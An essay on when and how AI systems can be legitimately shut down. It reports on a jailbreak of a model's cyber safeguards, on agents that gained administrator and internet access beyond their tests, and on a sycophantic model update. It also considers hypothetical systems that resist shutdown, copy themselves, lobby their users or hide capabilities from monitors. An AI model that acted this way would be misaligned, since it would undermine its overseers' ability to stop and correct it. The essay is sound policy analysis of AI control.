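Stopping a machine should in some ways be easier to defend than dismissing a chief executive. Few people feel that software deserves a hearing, as most do about a person accused of lying. The evidence for a shutdown might be a record of what the system did, which outsiders can examine, while the case against Altman rested on years of private conversations. A shutdown can also last for just a day while somebody checks the evidence, whereas a board can't easily take back a chief executive days after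 dismissing him without admitting defeat.

But a shutdown may be harder to sustain when it affects more people. OpenAI had 770 employees, and their threat to leave was enough to reverse Sam Altman's firing. Far more people would depend on an AI system used throughout the economy, and Newman thinks stopping it might be like shutting off the internet.

Microsoft's response is the closest parallel to an AI shutdown. The board could remove Altman from OpenAI, but Microsoft was ready to let him continue the same work with the same people. An operator has the same problem if it withdraws a model while another company still hosts a copy. Altman also got his job back without having to break into anything, because enough people wanted him back.

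The OpenAI board's complaint about Altman would carry more weight if it were about an AI system. The journalist Ezra Klein, whom Newman quotes, spoke to both sides and concluded that the dispute was "a pure fight over control", in which the directors felt they couldn't govern Altman. To many people this sounded like office politics. But if the operators of a powerful AI system found that it kept giving them false information about its own safety checks, they would have a strong reason to shut it down before it harmed anyone. They would still have to explain why a series of small discrepancies mattered, which the board never managed to do.

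### Stop first, then examine the reason

A board that waits until it can prove everything may act too late. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, suggests a way to act sooner while still requiring a reason. He wrote *The Once And Future Fable #3* in June 2026, days after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. He thought the government's case was baseless, but he still wrote that the White House "absolutely needs the ability" to demand that a model like Fable go offline if the government has a good reason, and that it should get "some deference" if it asserts an emergency. After that, he said, people need to look at the actual claims.

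He also thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when officials first asked, then argued with them while it was off. This was partly a political judgement, since refusing had made things worse for the company. But the same approach also makes sense as a general rule for stops that are easy to reverse, because a mistaken one does fairly little harm.

A useful change to the reader's argument is to allow that people can accept a shutdown for a short time on the word of somebody with authority, provided that a reason follows and they can test it. The OpenAI board had a little of this deference on the Friday, at least in the reader's account, but it gave no more specific reason before the deference ran out.

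The weakness is that anyone with the power can claim an emergency. An official who dislikes a company could claim one, get several days of deference and do a lot of damage before anyone examined the claim. Each baseless claim would also make people less willing to defer to the next one.

### Secret evidence and dangers that only experts can see

Deference is easiest to justify when publishing the evidence would do harm. If researchers found a simple question that made a model explain how to build a weapon, publishing the question to justify a shutdown would help anyone with a copy of the weights build it. Operators may also need to protect a colleague who came forward, as the OpenAI directors apparently did.

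OpenAI's review shows that the usual answer, letting a few trusted outsiders see the evidence, may settle little. OpenAI published a summary but kept the full report private, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes. Toner and McCauley complained that employees, the press and the public could not read it. At the trial more than two years later, the former director Shivon Zilis still objected that the company had not told the public what really happened. A secret review is more convincing if both sides choose the reviewers and agree beforehand which findings to publish. At OpenAI, a committee of the new board chose the law firm for the review after three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman had left.

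Public evidence can still mean nothing to most people. The government's case against Fable rested on a research report about the model's security skills, and Mowshowitz knew of only one outside expert who had read it, the security specialist Katie Moussouris. She judged it harmless, and Mowshowitz found her convincing. She may well have been right, but one expert's judgment is a weak basis for deciding whether to keep a model off or turn it back on.

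Consulting more experts helps if they judge independently. If each expert is right four times in five, the majority view of three is right about 90 per cent of the time, and that of five about 94 per cent. Experts who trained together or work for the same few companies tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps much less.

Mowshowitz also proposed an experiment whose result most people could understand without having to follow an argument about software flaws. Testers would take valuable, real software with an unrepaired flaw that Anthropic's stronger model, Mythos, could exploit but two other models could not. People who didn't know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it, some using Fable with the disputed technique and others using those two models. If Fable gave no extra help, the stated reason would fail.

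Mowshowitz reports that defenders of the order replied that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the escape matters even though the bear attacked nobody. He accepts this reasoning for many near misses, but thinks that nothing had escaped here, because the model had only repaired faulty code when asked. An experiment can measure how much harm a model makes possible, but people still have to agree on whether a failed safeguard is reason enough to stop the model when no harm followed.

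### A good reason that costs people their income

Suppose an employee would lose $2 million if the company stopped its main AI system, and expects to lose $10 million if the system causes a disaster. If they think only of themselves, they will support a shutdown when they put the probability of disaster above 20 per cent. In the earlier example with invented figures, society was better off stopping the system at any probability above 0.75 per cent. A reason can therefore easily justify a shutdown for society while nearly everyone at the company still opposes it.

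Better evidence would persuade this employee only if it showed that the danger was very likely. Compensation might work at a lower probability. If an insurance fund covered three-quarters of the loss, the employee would lose only $500,000 and would support the stop if the danger were 5 per cent likely. Microsoft's job offer did the opposite at OpenAI, since it protected people from what they stood to lose by opposing the board.

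Most people aren't this selfish, and many of OpenAI's staff cared about their work for its own sake. That may make them harder to win over, because no fund can compensate them for the end of a project they believe in. Compensation also has to be in place before the danger appears, because nobody would trust a promise from directors who might be removed within days.

### A bad reason that everyone likes

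The argument is about what people see as a good reason, and they can be wrong. For example, a false rumour might spread that a hospital's AI system deliberately gives older patients worse care. A minister might order the hospital to switch it off, and newspapers might praise the decision. Doctors working without the system would then miss more tumours, but the patients harmed wouldn't know that their scans had been misread. Nobody would campaign to bring the system back, so the shutdown could hold for years.

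Whether a shutdown lasts is therefore poor evidence of whether the reason for it was sound. The letter signed by 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff showed what they wanted and perhaps what they feared, but not whether Altman had been candid with the board, since most of them had never been present when he dealt with it.

### When the system argues its own case

Altman took an active part in the fight over his dismissal. Field describes 78 text messages that he and Murati exchanged over 14 hours, while she was in contact with the directors who had just removed him. The directors wouldn't let him join their meeting, but he could ask her how it was going and what would improve matters. Directors could likewise exclude an AI system from their discussions, and half the people present might still ask it for advice. A widely used system could also argue its case to each of its users separately.

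Never listening to the system would be a mistake, though, because it may know something its operators don't. The suspicious copy of its files, for example, may have been a backup an engineer requested. WilmerHale criticised the board for giving Altman no chance to respond. The safest course is probably to stop the system, preserve its records, and then question a copy of it that has no outside connections. Someone other than the person deciding could do the questioning and check every answer against other evidence.

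A reason for shutdown made up of many small incidents is the hardest kind to defend against a good advocate, who can explain the incidents away one at a time. Suppose there are ten incidents, each with a 70 per cent chance of being innocent. If they are unrelated, the chance that all ten are innocent is less than 3 per cent, so a board that accepted every explanation would almost certainly be accepting at least one false one. But the incidents may well be related. If a single misconfigured setting caused all ten, one true explanation would clear the system, so the board would need to check for a shared cause before relying on the 3 per cent figure.

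## How public and official reaction has upheld or reversed shutdowns

Altman's dismissal left every OpenAI model running. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models from all users, and the shutdown lasted nearly three weeks, although security experts, members of Congress and allied governments objected to or questioned it. This seems to conflict with the view that a shutdown holds only when people see a clear and legitimate reason. In other cases, a company reversed its decision within a day, and regulators grounded an aircraft for 20 months. Useful points of comparison are what reason people gave, whether others could check it, who had the authority, who bore the losses, who objected, and how long the stop lasted.

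### Nine hours on a Friday

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, believed they had found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of wording requests that gets round its safeguards.

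Amazon took its report to the government on Thursday evening. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Both models were still running when the deadline passed.

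At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that until further notice it would need a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere. He gave no basis for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising this, and Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

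Counting from Amazon's call, the decision took most of a day, and carrying it out took less than five hours. That was fast for a service that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use, and it was possible because one company controlled the service and chose to obey. The slowest part was the argument beforehand, when Anthropic refused to shut the service down voluntarily. Once it had a written order, it did so within an evening.

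The 90-minute deadline became the best-known detail of the affair. Four days later, a member of the House of Lords told the chamber that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes, and complained that the White House had gone "from a position of no AI regulation at all to 100% control", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But about nine hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the loss of access, so the deadline is a poor measure of how quickly a government can stop a model.

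### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's side on Saturday. As Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports, he said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had got past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. Officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he had refused. Sacks argued that anything that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition, and that Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. This was a fair point, because a company that has called its model dangerous will find it harder to dismiss a gap in the safeguards.

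The White House also said it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after finding that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked the access without needing a threat. Semafor reported that suspicion of Chinese access also contributed to the June order. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the Fable jailbreak.

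Within hours of the letter, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said it had received only "verbal evidence" from the government, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new models from reaching the public.

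After two weeks of testing, Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had gone beyond finding a flaw and written code to exploit it. But all eight other models that Anthropic named as having passed the same test could write equivalent code, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Outside security specialists had already made a similar argument in an open letter, which said that AI systems had been finding bugs and producing working exploits at a superhuman level since the previous year, according to Fortune (2026).

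Anthropic has the better case on the Amazon report itself, because other researchers can repeat a comparison with weaker models. The government's evidence is harder to assess. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, and Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but neither described the results.

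The government may have had a stronger reason than the one Sacks gave. Around the day of Fable's release, the head of the testing team at the UK's AI Security Institute reported "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of the model, according to The Stack. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities, whereas Amazon's technique unlocked a narrow one. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but someone could still have been close to finding one. An official who expected that to happen soon might reasonably have wanted Fable shut down before then. But that forecast needed its own evidence, and officials did not make the argument publicly.

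Some of the complaints were more about Anthropic's behavior than its model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. That may well be true, and if so, a more tactful company could have kept an equally risky model running.

### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately impose a licence requirement on a company, effective immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal basis plausible on its face but notes that no government official had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

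Treating access to Fable as an export is doubtful, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when somebody in Toronto types a question and reads the reply. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to some of it. One possible argument for counting access as an export is that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same rules exempt the finished form of ordinary software even though engineers can laboriously work backwards from it to the original code.

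The regulation Lutnick cited also fits his order badly. It concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries that includes Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals, and he didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

On 18 June, six days into the shutdown, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the order and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. They also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide.

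Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that this kind of letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler addressed only whether the order was lawful, not whether the procedure was fair. Even if a court had upheld the order, nobody outside the government could have known whether officials would treat the next company the same way.

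### Who lost access

Legion LegalTech, the customer that went to court, is an American company based in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its software team included Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that a company in a fast-moving field can't recover what it loses during a suspension. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion cited its contractual right to use Fable and claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under export law. Anthropic did not join the suit.

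The order also cut off people working to make the models safer. The UK's AI Security Institute had been testing both models and lost access to them. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Two weeks later, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. A more precise order might have exempted testers and the staff fixing the problem from the start.

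Foreign governments were alarmed less by the jailbreak than by learning that Washington could cut them off. Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that leaders worried arbitrary American rules could end projects in their countries. At the G7 summit in Evian, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, discussed ways to get advanced models to Europe through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). A British minister, answering questions in the Lords, pointed to £1.6 billion of investment in the country's own AI capabilities. Dex Hunter-Torricke, who runs the Center for Tomorrow think tank, said that US allies were "far too vulnerable now to the US techno-industrial complex" (Grenada Chronicle, 2026).

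*Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) and *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) both describe the result as a push for "sovereign" technology. If other countries build their own models, a future American order will reach fewer of the systems people use. A government that stops a model for a weak reason may therefore make it harder to stop a more dangerous one later. Whether this happens will depend on how much those countries spend, and building a competitive model is very expensive.

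### The terms of return

Sacks said on 13 June that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that specialists at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and at the National Security Agency judged the first changes insufficient, and the engineers made more.

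On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable was available again on 1 July.

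In return for this, or at least alongside it, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

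Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale has four criteria:

1. How far the jailbreak takes somebody beyond what existing tools can do.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort it takes to turn into a real attack.
4. How easily other people could discover it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score near zero on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on the third and fourth, since asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. If the government and the company had agreed on such a scale in May, they might still have disagreed that Friday, but they could have argued about a score, and other people could have followed the argument.

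There is little evidence that protest reversed this shutdown. Macron had sought European access, but the partial return of 26 June went only to American organisations. Legion wanted a judge to strike the order down, but the models came back eight days later after talks between Anthropic and the government. The order ended roughly as Sacks had said it would, after Anthropic closed the gap that Amazon had found. Both sides also had reasons to settle. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

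The case therefore counts against the strongest version of the reader's reply to Newman. A shutdown with a vague reason and doubtful legal authority held for about 19 days, far longer than OpenAI's board held out against Altman, because Lutnick, unlike the board, could compel obedience. But the two sides were negotiating an end to the shutdown during that time. If the government had wanted to keep Fable off for a year on the same evidence, the lawsuit, the questions from Congress and the anger abroad would have had more time to take effect.

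### Removing GPT-4o twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, and only the first removal was reversed. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been available for more than a year, without warning. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a better model that would spare people from choosing between several, and did not claim that GPT-4o was dangerous. Users protested on Reddit and X, many under the slogan #Keep4o, and within about a day Sam Altman said that paying customers could have the old model back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

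In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the protest over GPT-4o. Some users had built the model into their work, and others had come to treat it as a companion. Lai found that being denied a choice was important in turning private disappointment into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts help explain the protest, but they come only from people who cared enough to write, so they don't show how typical it was of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users.

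On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. With 800 million users, that is 800,000 people. Most users were on the free plan and could no longer select GPT-4o, so the share was higher among those who could. People protested again, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

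By the second removal, which held, most users had moved to newer models, and OpenAI had adjusted those models to make them warmer. It also gave two weeks' notice. Any of these changes could have weakened the protest, and the case doesn't show which one mattered most. The quality of the reason can't explain why the second removal held, because OpenAI gave a commercial reason both times.

OpenAI could have given safety as its reason for withdrawing GPT-4o. By November 2025 several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides, and OpenAI denied responsibility. Citing safety might have persuaded some of the protesters, but it would also have helped the families' lawyers. An operator facing lawsuits has a motive to give another reason for a safety shutdown, and the public then learns less about why the system stopped.

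OpenAI did give a safety reason for a smaller withdrawal in April 2025. An updated version of GPT-4o flattered users and praised plainly bad ideas. Users posted screenshots, so anyone could see the fault, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the release. The withdrawal held easily, and it was also very easy to accept because users got back a model they already knew.

### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

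OpenAI paused some of its research twice in the months after the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Axios reported the pause along with the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. On 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed the work on 1 October and described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

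OpenAI's response in September was an encouraging change from June. In June, its on-call staff saw an alert about agents gaining administrator access and let the test continue. In September, the company stopped its most valuable research over what it described as limited access. One likely reason for the change is that the damage from the July break-in had shown OpenAI's staff what such agents could do.

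The pauses were also much easier to sustain than withdrawing a product, because OpenAI ordered them, carried them out and bore most of the burden itself, while its customers could keep using ChatGPT. Delay hurts a company racing its competitors, but eleven days is a short delay.

OpenAI ended the two pauses on different grounds. It set the length of the August pause in advance. Staff and investors can easily accept a fixed length because they know what they are agreeing to, but the danger may outlast the pause. After the September pause, OpenAI addressed the fault that had caused it by keeping its most advanced training off the live internet. Outsiders still had to take the company's word for both the fault and the repair.

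### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, one stop held even though it was very costly. The first crash of a 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, then estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. A House committee made the analysis public a year later. The FAA reminded pilots how to handle the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people.

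Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. The FAA cited satellite tracking and wreckage from the Ethiopian crash, which pointed to a similarity with the first crash. Specialists elsewhere could check this evidence. Investigators in several countries later examined the flight-control software, which could repeatedly push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor.

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that it would cost the company more than $18 billion, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Boeing repeatedly predicted an early return. In December 2019 the head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, told Boeing's chief executive that the schedule was unrealistic and raised the concern that the company's public statements looked like an attempt to hurry the regulator. Boeing's board removed the chief executive later that month.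 Dickson lifted the order only in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned the software to compare readings from two sensors. He also required wiring changes and new training for pilots.

Several things helped the grounding hold. People could name the 346 dead, and nobody could plausibly call the danger speculative. Airlines had other aircraft, and from the spring of 2020 the pandemic reduced air travel, which made a grounded aircraft cost them less. Each country's regulator also made its own decision, so Boeing could not get the aircraft flying worldwide by persuading the FAA alone. European regulators waited until January 2021 to clear it, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023.

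This case is sobering for anyone hoping to stop an AI system before its first disaster. The regulator left the aircraft in service after one crash and an official forecast of more, and the lasting stop came only after the second crash.

### What people tell pollsters

Opinion polls suggest more public support for stopping AI than the GPT-4o protests do. In 2023 Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 51 per cent would support a pause on some kinds of AI research, with 25 per cent opposed. YouGov polls with different wording had found 58 to 61 per cent support, so wording alone may change the result by several points. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until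 it was proven safe and controllable.

These surveys are reasonable evidence that the public would not be broadly hostile to a pause. They are much weaker evidence about switching off a system that people use, because a respondent who supports a pause on research gives up nothing they have today. Pollsters could learn more by naming a service the respondent relies on, stating how long it would be off, and varying the reason for stopping it. Polls also count everyone equally, whereas the people who lose something in a shutdown tend to be the ones who write letters and threaten to cancel. A few determined customers got GPT-4o restored in a day, even though hundreds of millions of other users were indifferent.

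### Comparing the cases

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Stated reason | Could outsiders check it? | Who had authority | Who bore most of the cost | Who objected | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A jailbreak that threatened national security | Partly, and most who did disagreed | Commerce Department, on disputed legal grounds | Anthropic and its customers | Anthropic, security experts, a customer, allies | About 19 days |
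| GPT-4o, August 2025 | A better model had replaced it | Yes, by trying both | OpenAI | Attached users | Users | About a day, for paying users |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Few people still chose it | No, only OpenAI had the figures | OpenAI | Remaining users | Users | OpenAI did not give way |
| OpenAI's research, September 2026 | A model had gained internet access | No | OpenAI | OpenAI | No organised opposition | 11 days |
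| Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019 | Two similar fatal crashes | Yes, by investigators in several countries | Each country's regulator | Boeing and airlines | Boeing pressed for an early return | 20 months in the US |

A reason that others could check was neither necessary nor sufficient for a stop to last. OpenAI's users could compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o for themselves, and doing so made many of them angrier. The 737 MAX grounding had the clearest reason and lasted the longest, which fits the view that a checkable reason helps a stop last, but it also had the most powerful authorities behind it. Authority may decide whether a stop takes effect, while the reason matters more as the months pass and the financial costs grow. Only the grounding lasted long enough to test whether the reason matters more over time, so that part remains a guess.

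Five cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. Even if each stop lasted or failed at random, there would be about a 32 per cent chance that at least one of six unrelated yes-or-no features, each as likely to be present as absent, matched the results perfectly or was their exact opposite. The cases are also all famous, and an operator who quietly turns off a faulty system and leaves it off gets no press coverage, so the list probably includes too many disputes.

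The cases show that a company can withdraw a major model within hours, and that a regulator can keep an expensive product out of service for well over a year. So commercial pressure doesn't always prevent or reverse a shutdown, and a shutdown can hold even when the reason given for it is vague.

None of these cases involved a system that used its full abilities to resist being switched off. An aircraft can't copy itself, and Anthropic's engineers did not have to fight Fable for control of its servers. The nine hours between the government's ultimatum and the loss of access apparently did no harm, but a system that could read its operator's messages and was trying to stay on would have had that time to prepare.

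## Who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, and when it ends

In June 2026 the US government took Claude Fable 5 offline with an export rule. No American law on AI gives officials the power to stop a running system. According to Perez, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

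### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that any law on stopping a machine has to answer four questions:

1. What can people technically stop, how quickly, and with what side effects?
2. Who may stop it, under what conditions, and against whose objections?
3. What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
4. Whose knowledge counts when people order, check or contest one?

Anyone who sees danger on an escalator can press the stop button, but a person who sees an AI agent causing danger may have no way to stop it. Perez imagines an agent that controls an oven and lets it overheat while only a child is at home. The child can see the smoke but can't stop the agent without an account on the system. Perez would require such equipment to have a manual control that anyone could use without a password.

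A fifth question is what conditions the operator should have to meet before the system is restored, and who decides whether it has met them. Perez doesn't list this with the other four, but complains that existing rules almost entirely neglect it.

What people can technically stop is already complicated. Perez identifies six places to interrupt an agent, usually under the control of different companies.

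| Where people can interrupt the agent | Who usually controls it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The business using the agent | The agent's program, by another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That business or a cloud company | The program, if somebody restarts it elsewhere |
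| The servers running the model | The model's developer | The program, with requests already sent |
| The chips | A chip maker or regulator | Work on chips already sold |
| The electricity supply | A utility or data centre | Effects on other companies' systems |

### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it: the European Union's AI Act, two South Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

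Some of the seven have little to do with dangerous systems. The Californian law requires a developer to cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The Chinese measures mainly let regulators suspend services that spread illegal content or refuse to correct violations. Only EU law, Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. No rule in force covers the chips or the electricity supply.

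The survey somewhat understates what governments can do, because Perez left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. California's regulator didn't need an AI law to suspend Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars. The gap in shutdown powers is widest for general-purpose models and software agents, which have no older regulator.

### The European stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, the Act's term for those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education. The company that supplies one must design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The business using the system assigns people to oversee it. But the Act doesn't specify who may order them to press the button or on what evidence, and no public authority may press it.

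Article 26(5) also requires a business to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that following the supplier's instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must inform the supplier and the national regulator. The business therefore decides for itself whether it must stop, usually without being able to inspect the model, and it suspends only its own use. If one hospital finds that a diagnostic system misses tumours, other hospitals may go on using it.

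The regulator can then order the supplier to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most, and can act itself if the supplier doesn't. The European Commission can also require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model, and can impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the company refuses. On paper, these powers go well beyond anything in American AI law. But three weeks is a long time if the danger is an agent that copies itself. Perez also points out that the Act sets the order in which companies must inform one another, but not the order in which they must act, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

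### South Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization is much closer to what people mean by a kill switch. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to.

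This is a good trigger for a fast-moving danger, because nobody has to be hurt first and an official, not the company, judges the risk. However, the science minister can recommend but not require that companies build in an emergency shutdown, so an official could order a shutdown that a company has no means of carrying out. Perez also objects that every agency holds the power and no institution exists to coordinate its use. An official using the power for the first time would have to work out whom to call while the danger continued. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

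Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies may require them to do so. The weakness is that neither provision applies before such an incident.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would be the first American law to let officials stop a running AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The sponsors' text, dated 13 July, would cover a company that runs an AI system, offers it to others online, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing used to develop the system must also have been worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.

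The revenue test may exclude the newest models. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and had earned nothing in 2025, so the test would exclude it if the bill's word "technology" means a single model rather than a line of products. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and could use an update to include new models.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The department could order any of these after a "covered incident", which means one of four things happening outside structured testing:

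1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator didn't intend, and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by getting hold of its own weights.

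The secretary of homeland security would make the decision, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or other technical means, and report to Congress. This is a clear improvement on the European rules because the department would have to establish that the system is off.

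Violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a product that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, the higher fine would be ruinous. A product that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in over $20 million a day, so its owner could pay the fine and have revenue left over. The department could also ask the attorney general to go to court, which would probably matter more to the largest companies.

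A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order. The request would not suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

As Perez points out, the bill sets no end date for a shutdown and no conditions for restoring the system. A company has to ask for reconsideration before it has had much chance to fix anything. If it repaired the fault in the tenth week, both deadlines would have passed, and the company would depend on the secretary's goodwill to have the shutdown lifted.

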